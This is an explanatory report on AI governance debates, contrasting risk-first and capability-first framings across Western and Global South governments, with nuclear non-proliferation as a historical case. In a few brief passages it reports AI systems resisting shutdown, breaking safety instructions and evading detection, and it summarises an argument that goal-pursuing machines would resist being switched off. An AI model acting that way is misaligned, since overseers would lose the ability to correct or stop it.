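# Risk-focused and capability-focused framings of emerging technology governance in Western and Global South policy debates

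## What the two framings are and who uses them

Governments frame debates about new technologies in two ways. Those that use the risk-focused framing start with the harm a technology could do and ask which limits, tests and oversight would prevent it. Those that use the capability-focused framing start with who can obtain, build and use the technology, and ask for access, skills, infrastructure and finance. Nuclear energy and genetically modified crops both led to long disputes between the two sides, and artificial intelligence (AI) has led to another.

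In 2026, the US government speaks mainly of adoption and growth, the European Union and several European governments speak of risk, and some developing countries are pressing for safety rules themselves. Commentators often associate risk with the West and capability with the Global South, which describes these positions poorly. The Global South is a loose name for the countries of Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and most of developing Asia.

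### What a frame is

In *Framing*, the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993) described framing as selecting "some aspects of a perceived reality" and making them easier to notice and remember than the rest. A full frame consists of a problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. In Entman's example, the cold war frame in American news, the problem was a civil war abroad, the cause was communist rebels, the judgement was that this was atheistic aggression, and the remedy was American support for the other side. Many texts include only some of these parts.

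Framing can change what people decide even when the facts stay the same. Entman describes an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72 percent chose the certain one, but only 22 percent did when the same options were described in terms of deaths (400 for certain, or a two-thirds chance of 600).

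What a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. Entman observes that before the 1991 Gulf War, American news coverage presented two remedies, war now or sanctions with war probably later, and rarely mentioned negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Calling a position a frame is a reason to check what it omits, and doesn't imply that the position is false or insincere.

Suppose a health ministry is thinking of putting an AI system that reads scans and answers nurses' questions into its rural clinics. The two framings fill the slots like this:

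| | Risk-focused framing | Capability-focused framing |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | The system may give dangerous advice or leak patients' records | Patients go without a diagnosis that the system could help to provide |
| Cause | The developer never tested it on these patients or in their language, and nobody monitors it | The clinics lack power, connections, trained staff and money, and a foreign firm controls the model |
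| Judgement | It is wrong to experiment on people who cannot protect themselves | It is wrong that a useful tool reaches rich patients first |
| Remedy | Independent tests, a human check on each decision, incident reports, power to withdraw the system | Finance, training, local data and the means to adapt and run the system at home |

Evidence supports both framings. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations expert body, reports that AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. It also reports that models produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little training data than in English. The Indian screening prevented blindness because a care network already existed to treat the people it identified. A ministry that funded only safety tests or only software would have missed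 the need for that network.

### Where governments argue about AI

Most of the international argument takes place in five forums.

- The AI summits, a series that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, bring together governments, companies and researchers and usually end in declarations that bind nobody.
- The UN General Assembly gives every member state one vote, and its resolutions can establish norms, meaning shared expectations about how states should behave, even where they create no binding law.
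- The UN Security Council has fifteen members, five of them permanent and able to veto its decisions, and it takes up AI as a matter of international peace and security.
- The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly UN meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society, which first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026 with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.
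- The Scientific Panel consists of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and assess the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts without prescribing policy.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the Dialogue and the Panel, restricts both to non-military AI. It lists both "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems and "capacity gaps" in developing countries among the Dialogue's subjects, so the mandate contains both framings without ranking them.

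Speakers do rank the two framings. On 23 September 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and co-chair of the Panel, presented nearly all of the risk framing to the Security Council. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he warned of systems that act against instructions and try to evade detection, and named three threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. He called for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared way to report them, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also called for the licensing of frontier AI.

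Two months earlier in Geneva, the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, ranked the priorities in the opposite order. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) calls AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South. The problem, in the South Centre's view, is that most developing countries cannot build, govern or benefit from AI, which it attributes to a widening digital divide. It holds that rules lack legitimacy unless the South has an equal voice in writing them. Its remedies include a Global Fund on AI, mandatory technology transfer, open-source AI and national control over training data. It treats safety as one more thing that countries need the means to do, and wants them to have institutions that can "test, evaluate and verify AI systems".

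### The vocabulary

The word "capability" can cause confusion in this debate because it has three meanings. In the capability-focused framing, it means a country's ability to build, use and govern a technology. Engineers use the plural for what a model can do, as when the Panel warns that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern them. The economist Amartya Sen's "capability approach" judges development by what people are really able to do and be. A gain in one sense may not bring a gain in another. A new model may write better code without any hospital in Malawi becoming better able to run it, and a government may build a large data centre without making its rural patients any freer to live a healthy life.

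On the risk side, misuse means deliberate harmful use, such as fraud or a cyberattack. Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them and nobody can reliably correct them. The Panel cites laboratory cases in which systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Both terms are used most often about frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, which a few companies build, mainly in the United States and China. In a rural clinic, an AI system would probably be most likely to hurt a patient through plain error, which is neither misuse nor loss of control, and speeches about catastrophe do little to address it.

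Gordon LaForge (2024), in *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance*, contrasts misuse with "missed use", the loss when a beneficial application arrives late or never. LaForge also argues that efforts to contain AI would entrench the large companies of rich countries. This is usually called gatekeeping, where safety rules keep a technology in the hands of those who already have it, whether or not that is the intent.

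Power concentration occurs when a few companies or states gather economic, political or military power based on AI. Dependency is much the same relationship from the position of those who rely on foreign models, chips or cloud services that the supplier or its government can withdraw. The two framings come closest on these concerns, which largely involve the same companies. Bengio listed concentration of power among security threats, and Chinasa Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe dependency as a modern form of technological colonialism.

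The remedies can still conflict. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, free a country from dependence on the supplier. A health ministry, for example, can keep sensitive data in the country, and the producer cannot revoke its access. But the Panel points out that users can also remove the safeguards, and that the producer can neither see misuse nor stop it.

The AI divide is the gap between countries in computing power, data, skills and institutions for building, using and governing AI. The Panel starts with a narrower definition based only on who has access to AI, then calls that definition insufficient. A country whose clinics subscribe to a foreign model has access, but it may have no engineers to adapt the model, no regulator able to inspect it and no way to keep it running if the supplier leaves. Capacity-building is support that helps a country gain those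 resources, skills and institutions. The term can mean anything from a week's training course to a shared supercomputer, which is one reason almost every government can endorse it.

### Who counts as the Global South, and the problem of China

The Global South is a political grouping that has little to do with the equator. UN Trade and Development broadly defines it as Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, Asia without Israel, Japan and South Korea, and Oceania without Australia and New Zealand. Okolo and Raji prefer the term "Global Majority" for countries in these regions that have suffered socioeconomic marginalisation and whose people have been treated as racial minorities. The Heinrich Böll Stiftung's *The Global South in Search of Leadership* (2026) counts every country outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Read literally, that definition includes Russia and excludes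 Mexico, Chile and Costa Rica.

China's place in the Global South is disputed. Its foreign minister, Wang Yi, declared in July 2023 that China was "naturally a member" as the world's largest developing country. According to the Böll article, Chinese officials had rarely used the term until then, and India's failure to invite China to a summit of Global South countries that January helped to change this. India left China out again in August 2024, when 123 countries took part (The Tribune, *123 countries joined Voice of Global South Summit; China, Pakistan not invited*, 2024). According to the Indian think tank Takshashila, Chinese analysts defend China's membership by citing a 2004 UN Development Programme report that listed China in the group, and they accuse Western politicians of using the definition to divide developing countries.

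Income alone does not settle whether a country counts as developing. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* lists six countries that rose to a higher income group in July 2026, and China is not among them. By October the Wall Street Journal was describing China as on the verge of high-income status. *The 'developed country' label is actually a trap* (2026), an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, responded that a high-income country is not the same as a developed one and warned against attempts to separate China from other developing countries.

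Whether the Global South includes China matters a great deal for AI, because American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Without China, the Global South contains neither of the world's two AI powers. Anyone describing what "the South" has or wants from AI therefore needs to say whether that includes China. Counting China separately is usually the least misleading choice.

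### Who uses which framing in 2026

The old map had a basis. LaForge wrote in 2024 that countries with advanced AI industries worried mainly about misuse and developing countries more about missed use, and Washington at the time had an executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. Two years later the Security Council meeting at which Bengio spoke showed a different line-up. 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese news agency report on the meeting, give the main positions:

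- France, in the chair, argued that AI must not develop faster than people can understand, evaluate and control its risks.
- Britain's foreign secretary held that the large benefits of AI depend on having regulation in place.
- Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, told the Council that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to press pause.
- China asked for equal weight on development and security.
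- Russia wanted each state to decide on its own controls.

The United States also rejected international controls on AI, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

Speakers at a Security Council meeting on "Artificial Intelligence and International Security" are likely to talk about danger, just as speakers at a Dialogue with a mandate to close digital divides are likely to talk about capacity. The French and British speeches about risk are therefore weaker evidence than they look, though the EU's AI Act also focuses on risk, sorting systems into unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. The American speech is stronger evidence, because Kratsios resisted the theme of the meeting. But he did not speak for everyone in American AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who run two of the leading developers, addressed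 the same meeting and asked for international cooperation on measuring what frontier models can do.

Among developing countries, Costa Rica has gone furthest in asking for common rules. At the Geneva Dialogue it suggested "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, a basic level at which national AI rules can work together. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) lists what this could involve: shared terms, comparable risk classes, compatible incident reports and tests in many languages. These measures are modest, and none would stop a company from training a model. Costa Rica has reason to care about digital security. *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) reports that a ransomware attack in 2022 hit more than 20 of its government agencies and cost about 2.4 percent of annual GDP.

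Okolo and Raji describe two other risk-focused proposals, a Kenyan bill that would require licences for AI and robotics and a Nigerian bill with risk assessments and penalties, though neither had become law when they wrote. Individuals also depart from their region's usual framing. Maria Ressa of the Philippines, the Panel's other co-chair, called the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" too high in a United Nations press release (2026).

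Wiaterek and colleagues reject the choice between the two framings. They treat safety as a condition of lasting development, because people will not adopt technology they cannot trust and investors will not fund it. On that view, the budget that pays for the clinic's power supply should also pay for testing the clinic's system in the local language.

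## The arguments for putting risk first and for putting capability first

People who want limits on AI and people who want wider access to it disagree about what should come first when money, staff and political attention run short. Few on either side deny that AI carries risks or think that poor countries should go without it. Each side's argument rests on several premises, and a reader can accept some of them without the rest.

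### The case for putting risk first

The argument for putting risk first begins with harms that nobody could undo, such as a mistake that killed everyone or left one group in permanent control. A ministry can, by contrast, withdraw a faulty diagnostic system. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes one way an irreversible harm could happen: machines far more capable than people may arrive soon, and a machine that pursues an objective has a reason to resist anyone who tries to switch it off. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?*, give a less dramatic reason for worry, which is that companies keep building more capable neural networks although nobody fully understands how these networks reach their decisions.

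These harms would also cross borders, so no country could protect itself alone. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from a Beijing-based forum, gives this as a main reason for a global framework. Crime already crosses borders in this way on a smaller scale. In Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), a panel discussion, Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy described scam centres in Myanmar and Cambodia where hundreds of thousands of people work as operators. The scams cost Americans alone billions of dollars a year, and Kraprayoon expects voice cloning and automated phishing to make the centres more effective. Abungu and colleagues worry that somebody in a country with poor oversight could train a dangerous model or modify one that a developer has released freely.

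If a harm is both irreversible and global, waiting for complete evidence means waiting until it has happened. For this reason, the precautionary principle supports acting against a serious threat before scientists have settled how large it is. In 2025, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) listed precaution among the principles that guide how states' climate duties are interpreted, as Rajamani (2026) explains in *Untangling the Gordian knot*. But inaction can also cause irreversible harm, such as the death of a patient because a useful tool came too late. Anyone who appeals to precaution therefore still has to decide which irreversible loss matters more.

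Longtermists hold that future people matter as much as people alive now and could vastly outnumber them, which would make extinction far worse than eight billion deaths. People can care about their descendants without going that far. Under the 1992 UN climate convention, states should protect the climate for "present and future generations", which gives future people a claim, but not one that outweighs everything else.

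### The case for putting capability first

The capability-first argument also starts with deaths, but these are preventable and happening now. People die from what LaForge calls missed use when a tool that would have saved them exists but their clinic doesn't have it. Developing countries once made this argument about medicines. The world trade agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, required its members to grant drug patents lasting at least 20 years. As Abungu and colleagues recount, HIV/AIDS was then ravaging South Africa and Brazil, and developing countries led by South Africa insisted that public health came before patents. The parallel with AI is imperfect because doctors knew that the drugs worked, whereas the number of lives an AI system would save is mostly a guess until somebody tries it in the places that need it.

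Another premise is that latecomers become dependent. Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, quote a forecast by the investor Kai-Fu Lee that developing countries will have to bargain with China or the United States, whichever supplies most of their AI software, and become its "economic dependent". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how leaders could make a temporary lead last by filing patents on an unprecedented scale, or by using their influence while they have it to shape international rules in their favour. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, add that infrastructure and standards are hard to reverse once countries have settled on them.

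This is a better argument for building skills and institutions early than for buying early, since buying a foreign model is one way to become dependent.

The last premise is that countries without capacity cannot govern AI, because a regulator that cannot run tests has to rely on the developer's claims. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, found concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability in only 26.8 percent of the states measured. On the Brookings panel, Maia Levy Daniel of the Trust and Safety Foundation described Latin American bills that require risk assessments without explaining how to carry them out, with Brazil's bill as the main exception.

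The argument for putting risk first also depends on capable government agencies. Abungu and colleagues want governments to assess powerful modified models before release. They concede that this works only where the responsible agencies have money and competent staff, which most countries of the Global South have lacked. But they argue that India and Singapore, where such models are most likely to appear, already run effective tax authorities and could build effective AI regulators if they thought it important enough.

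### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers. A country of 20 million people can put AI into its clinics now and save 2,000 lives a year. Its government considers waiting two years, which would cost 4,000 lives. Suppose that waiting has a single benefit, a smaller chance of a catastrophe that kills the whole population. If waiting lowers that chance by an amount *p*, it saves 20,000,000 × *p* lives on average, so it pays only if

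20,000,000 × *p* > 4,000, which means *p* > 0.0002.

That is 0.02 percentage points, or one chance in 5,000.

Here *p* is the amount by which this country's waiting reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe, not the total risk. A 5 percent total risk does not by itself mean that a two-year delay clears the bar, even though the bar looks low, because companies abroad will train the next models whether or not the country's clinics use the current ones. If the clinics' subscriptions add enough to developers' income to raise the risk by one in ten million, waiting saves two of the country's people on average but leads to 4,000 deaths. Counting all eight billion people alive raises the benefit to 800 lives, which is still fewer than the 4,000 lost.

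A rule that binds the developers could do far more, because it acts on the source of the risk.

| Policy (all numbers invented) | Lives lost at home through delay | Fall in the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points | Lives saved at home on average | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The country waits two years on its own | 4,000 | 0.00001 | 2 | −3,998 |
| Developers accept limits and clinics keep using existing models | 0 | 0.1 | 20,000 | +20,000 |
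| Developers accept the same limits but clinics wait two years | 4,000 | 0.1 | 20,000 | +16,000 |
| Developers accept weaker limits and clinics wait two years | 4,000 | 0.01 | 2,000 | −2,000 |

The government can therefore want fast deployment at home and restraint in frontier development without contradicting itself. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft treaty that takes roughly this approach. It would halt dangerous development by capping the computing power used for advanced AI, while countries around the world continued to share the benefits of safe systems.

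The combination stops working when limits on frontier models also restrict what clinics can use. That could happen if regulators banned open-weight releases, if developers short of computing power served richer customers first, or if a supplier's government cut off exports in the name of safety. Even a rule that leaves existing models alone does harm if it delays better ones. If the next generation of models would save 3,000 lives a year instead of 2,000, a two-year pause would mean 2,000 more deaths in this country, and the rule would have to cut the risk by more than 0.01 percentage points to be worth it.

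The calculation also compares two estimates of very unequal quality. Researchers can run a trial to estimate lives saved in clinics, but nobody can measure a change of 0.02 percentage points in the chance of something that has never happened.

Counting future generations makes this worse. If the government counted 50 billion people, living and unborn, even the one-in-ten-million effect would justify holding back the clinics, and longtermists usually count far more people than that. The decision would then depend on a guess that the clinics raise the risk. That guess could easily be backwards, since experience with AI might make the country a better regulator and so lower the risk. This seems a good reason not to let such tiny effects decide whether patients get treatment.

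In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) applies a calculation of this kind to AI far beyond human ability. Counting only people who already exist, he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Giving extra weight to the worst-off shortens the recommended wait further. In the full abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom favours reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. The invented country wants nearly the reverse, because it would benefit from models that already exist rather than from a future one.

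In a post introducing the paper, also titled *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that the paper leaves out the perspective of minimising existential risk and cannot settle which timeline is best overall. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström nonetheless reads it as an argument for acceleration, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

### Two accounts of concentrated power

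Both sides fear concentrated power, but they have different events in mind. Researchers who study catastrophic risk often describe a small group seizing a state. In a scenario from *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a company executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's next AI system and begin using it for their own ends. An ordinary coup needs many conspirators, any of whom might refuse to take part or reveal the plot, but advanced AI could do their work.

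A coup may not be necessary. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that governments today depend on police and soldiers who come from the population and can disobey. A government with automated surveillance and weapons would depend on them less and might be able to stop protests before they put pressure on it.

The dependency account describes harm that can occur without anyone breaking the law. Mohamed and colleagues divide the world into metropoles, which hold power, and peripheries, which live with the metropoles' decisions. Writers on "data colonialism" argue that companies now take data about people much as colonial powers took land and labour. Much data labelling is done by poorly paid people in countries with weak labour laws. The British firm Cambridge Analytica tested its election tools in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, partly because data protection was weaker there than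 in Britain. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) reports on two networks that extend the criticism to the minerals, land, energy and water behind AI infrastructure.

Each account omits something that the other covers. If the United States made an AI-enabled coup impossible on its own soil, a country like Malawi would be somewhat safer, but the same foreign companies would still supply its AI, and its citizens would still have no vote over them. The dependency account contains too little about rulers at home, even though national control over data puts people's records within reach of their own government. Segun and colleagues describe facial-recognition cameras in Uganda that police credit with more than 836 arrests, while activists there point to the government's poor record on human rights. The dependency account also has no place for an AI system that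 nobody in the metropole or the periphery controls.

The evidence for dependency is stronger because it has already happened. A coup of the kind described has no precedent, but it might be much harder to reverse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* covers both concerns, since it discusses how power could become concentrated within countries and between them. The two still need different remedies, because stricter oversight inside an American laboratory makes a coup less likely but doesn't stop a supplier from cutting off a ministry that depends on it.

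### The decolonial critique

Decolonial critics object to the safety agenda as well as to who owns the machines. Mohamed and colleagues, two of whom worked at the AI company DeepMind, use "coloniality" for the patterns of power that outlast colonial rule. They see an example in the Asilomar principles, an early set of AI guidelines that covered autonomous weapons and the safety of human-level AI, but not the fact that people in the conflict zones of developing countries feel such dangers first.

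Ben Kereopa-Yorke, who spoke for Oceania on the Brookings panel and has Māori ancestry, went much further, arguing that the AI safety movement has failed and become a "technological theology" that chases undefined futures while data centres use up water and power in a region losing land to the sea. Kereopa-Yorke wants people to ask, "Safety for whom?"

The question is fair and shows how few people have set the agenda, but it doesn't show that the risks on that agenda are small. If loss of control ever killed everyone, it would kill people in Tuvalu too. People outside the West also worry about catastrophe. Abungu, Malonza and Adan, who work with the ILINA Program, a Kenyan research group, take the danger seriously enough to complain that Western researchers treat the Global South as a bystander to it. Researchers can test by experiment the separate claim that talk of distant catastrophe draws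 attention away from present harm.

Mohamed and colleagues warn that careless users of their own theory can reduce real lives to "West and the rest", or speak for the oppressed.

The critique is at least as much of a problem for people who put capability first. Mohamed and colleagues blame the failure of many development projects on paternalism and the belief that technology can fix any problem, and they see the same attitudes returning with AI. They also describe an American algorithm that selected patients for extra care using past health spending as a measure of need, and so turned away Black patients more often than white ones. A tool like that could save 2,000 lives a year on average while excluding people who had never been able to afford a doctor.

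Some Southern groups accept both framings. In *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a submission to the UN meeting in Geneva, the Global Digital Justice Forum asks for public money to build AI research centres across the South. It also asks for binding rules, compulsory risk assessments before high-risk systems come into use, and precaution as the baseline for all AI.

### Is safety a luxury for rich countries?

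Iluobe and Selvan set out the argument that AI safety is a luxury, then answer it. According to this argument, a government short of nurses, teachers and power stations has good reason to put uncertain or distant risks last, and will turn to AI safety once it has met more basic needs. They also quote the Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu, who said that Africa should not even talk about AI while people lack electricity. That remark counts against all spending on AI, including the spending that capability-first governments want.

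They first reply that the most important risks for Africa are not distant. Segun and colleagues report that altered audio clips and social media bots spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 elections and worsened ethnic tension. Iluobe and Selvan also doubt that poverty alone explains the neglect of safety, because optimistic talk and lobbying by large technology firms influence which problems governments notice.

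This reply works for election fraud and surveillance, but it is much weaker for loss of control, where a poor country would gain almost nothing by paying for its own research. A national laboratory for frontier risk may well be a luxury for Malawi, for example, but a country can contribute in cheaper ways. It can take a negotiating position and vote for a rule that binds developers, as in the second row of the table, where its own people gain and lose nothing. It can attach conditions to any large data centre on its territory, since Abungu and colleagues expect that developers could train dangerous models there. Neighbours can also share costs, as in the proposal by Segun and colleagues for one African AI safety institute.

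### The charge of gatekeeping

LaForge argues that licensing and heavy reporting duties might suit Brussels or Beijing but could hold back start-ups, slow adoption and even put human rights at risk in Nairobi or Brasília. The World Internet Conference accuses some countries of pursuing strategic advantage through export controls "under the guise of" controlling technology. Alibaba Cloud and Tencent contributed to its report, and Chinese technology companies have an obvious interest in export controls, though that does not make the accusation false.

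Motives are hard to prove, so it is more useful to ask whom a rule burdens. Export controls restrict foreign buyers but not domestic ones. A reporting requirement for every developer burdens the smallest most. A cap on the largest training runs restricts the few companies that can afford them, so it would be a poor way to protect those companies. The lobbying that Iluobe and Selvan describe favours adoption over safety, which also suggests that gatekeeping is too simple an explanation.

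Even so, a cap could let companies that had already trained the strongest models keep them while preventing newcomers from ever catching up. A country outside the leading group therefore has reason to demand access to existing systems as part of any such deal. LaForge does not reject controls on misuse either, but asks that the risks that matter to developing countries get equal weight and that those countries have a prominent say in setting the agenda.

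### Does safety help development?

Wiaterek and colleagues support their claim that safety is a condition of lasting development largely with examples. They credit the success of M-PESA, a Kenyan mobile money service, partly to security that reassured its users. They blame neglect of local risks for failures like the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost more than $2 billion and never operated. They also put the cost of cybercrime to African nations in 2021 at 10 percent of GDP, or $4.12 billion, which implies a GDP of about $41 billion for the whole continent. Africa's actual GDP is many times that, so at least the percentage is far too high.

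Iluobe and Selvan call the trade-off between safety and innovation "largely artificial". This is often true for a clinic, because the people who would suffer from a bad system also decide whether to trust it. If three months of testing in local languages raised the number of lives saved each year in the invented country from 2,000 to 2,500, the delay would mean 500 fewer lives saved at the start, but the improvement would make up for them within a year of deployment. After a two-year delay, the same improvement would take eight years to make up for the lives lost.

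The claim is weakest for dangers that fall mainly on outsiders. A developer that spends heavily to prevent loss of control protects people worldwide, most of whom will never be its customers, but the spending may not make its product any better at reading scans. Developers won't do enough of this work for the trust and investment it brings them, so somebody has to require or fund it.

### Borrowing from climate law

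Climate law offers a way to divide the work when everyone shares a danger but only a few countries have the means to deal with it. The Global Digital Justice Forum wants its principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" to be a foundational norm of AI governance. *Common but Different Futures* (Ray, 2022) had already proposed a narrower version that covered AI's effect on the climate.

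Under the principle, all states share a common duty, but some must do more than others. The Rio Declaration of 1992 gave two reasons for this: developed countries had put more pressure on the environment, and they had more money and technology. States have disputed the first reason ever since. At the Paris climate talks in 2015, Abungu and colleagues write, India insisted that rich countries carry the stricter duties, and the final agreement says that developed countries should take the lead while it only encourages the others to move towards the same targets.

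The ICJ's opinion of July 2025 accepted both grounds. According to Rajamani, the Court cited figures attributing 57 percent of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019 to developed countries, and 0.4 percent to the least developed countries. It also held that the principle guides the interpretation of existing obligations but creates no new ones. In practice much depends on due diligence, which The Global Observatory's *Whose Responsibility?* (2026) explains as a test of whether a state took sufficient care, whatever the outcome. States with more resources must meet a stricter standard.

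Capability, as a ground for assigning responsibility, applies to AI fairly easily. A state with leading laboratories and skilled regulators can test models and pay for other countries to do so. Past contribution is harder to apply. Scientists can add up each country's emissions, but no AI catastrophe has occurred for which anyone could divide the blame. The Global Digital Justice Forum points to a different debt, the long-term damage that extraction in the digital economy has done to the South. That damage could justify compensation or public finance, but it does little to settle who should stop training which model.

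Exemptions are also more dangerous for AI than for the climate. Warming depends on the sum of everyone's emissions, so excusing a small emitter adds little warming. But a single laboratory developing frontier AI in an exempt country might cause a disaster. It would be safer to apply the same limits to anyone who trains a model above a given size, and to let the duty to pay and to share technology vary with a country's means.

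A treaty that sorted countries by development status would also have to classify China. The ICJ read the Paris Agreement to mean that a state's status as developed or developing can change over time. It described a spectrum, with developed states at one end and the least developed at the other. According to Rajamani, Judge Xue, who is Chinese, objected that this left 110 developing countries in between without any clear criteria. China is one of them. If it kept its developing-country status under an AI treaty, one of the two countries that build almost all frontier models would have lighter duties.

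## Historical cases: nuclear energy and genetically modified crops

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) assigns states different duties depending on whether they exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so, and the treaty classes them as nuclear-weapon states. Every other member had to give up the option of building a bomb. In return, those members received promises of peaceful nuclear technology and of disarmament, and they have complained for decades that the promises were not kept.

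The positions were nearly reversed for genetically modified (GM) crops. The main exporters wanted few limits on the crops, and most developing countries asked for precaution.

### From Atoms for Peace to the treaty

On 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower told the UN General Assembly that knowledge of the bomb would spread to other nations, "possibly all others". In the same speech, *Atoms for Peace* (Eisenhower, 1953), he proposed that governments with nuclear material give some of it to an international agency, which would guard it and distribute it for use in medicine and farming, and to generate electricity in the "power-starved areas of the world". He liked the plan partly because it could start before countries agreed on a worldwide inspection system.

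American help with peaceful nuclear technology brought many countries closer to a bomb. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, tells this history in the Asterisk article *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. Enrichment plants make reactor fuel and reprocessing plants recover plutonium from spent fuel, but both can also produce material for the core of a weapon. From the 1950s, a dozen countries seriously considered or pursued nuclear weapons, with Sweden, Canada and Australia among the first.

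Washington and Moscow, enemies in most other respects, worked together to stop this, and serious negotiations began in Geneva in 1965. Four articles in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text as the UN disarmament office publishes it, contain the core of the bargain:

- **Article II.** States without nuclear weapons undertake not to receive, make or otherwise acquire them.
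- **Article III.** The same states accept safeguards, meaning that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks all their peaceful nuclear material. The safeguards must avoid "hampering the economic or technological development" of the members.
- **Article IV.** All members have an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. They undertake to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, with attention to the needs of developing areas.
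- **Article VI.** All members undertake to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

The first two duties are much more precise than the last two. An inspector can compare a store of uranium with a government's declaration, but nobody can measure "fullest possible", and Article VI has no deadline. The other members can't tighten the wording on their own because any amendment needs the consent of every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty. Their best leverage was the decision on whether to extend the treaty, due 25 years after it took effect, and in 1995 the members extended it indefinitely.

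### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

India stayed out of the NPT. In May 1974 it set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had sold it. The United States had supplied heavy water for the reactor. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) reports that Kissinger, then secretary of state, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy". Advisers offered him a choice between a large, well-publicised conference and a discreet meeting of the most advanced nuclear industrial states, and he chose the meeting.

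Seven governments founded what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. They wanted to close a gap in the NPT, which required safeguards on exported material and equipment but did nothing to discourage exporters from selling sensitive know-how. Their 1975 guidelines called for restraint in such sales and listed items that a supplier should export only under IAEA safeguards. The guidelines are voluntary, but members write them into their own export laws.

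The group has become stricter since then. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*, a country that wants reactors or enrichment equipment from a member must now have safeguards on all its nuclear activities. In 1992, after discovering how close Iraq had come to a bomb, the members added a second list for goods with both civilian and weapons uses, such as lasers and machine tools.

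The American papers are relevant to the charge of gatekeeping because they record officials' private discussions of their motives. In a July 1974 paper, the State Department based its case on the danger of nuclear war, but also warned that countries with nuclear capabilities would feel more independent, "diminishing American influence". American officials expected France to cooperate partly because the spread of enrichment plants would hurt French investments in France's own plants. French diplomats feared that countries without a nuclear industry would see the group as a "cartel", and France joined only after Kissinger promised that the group would decide by consensus. The founders therefore had commercial and political reasons to keep the technology scarce as well as a real danger to point to, and either motive could have produced the same export rules.

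### The complaint about access and disarmament

The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, still makes the French diplomats' point. Speaking for the movement at the 2026 NPT review conference, Indonesia objected to "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries and told suppliers not to use safety and security as a pretext for denying them technology (*Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia*, 2026). It gave the same warning about small modular reactors, a newer and more compact design, which the movement feared could bring new conditions for access.

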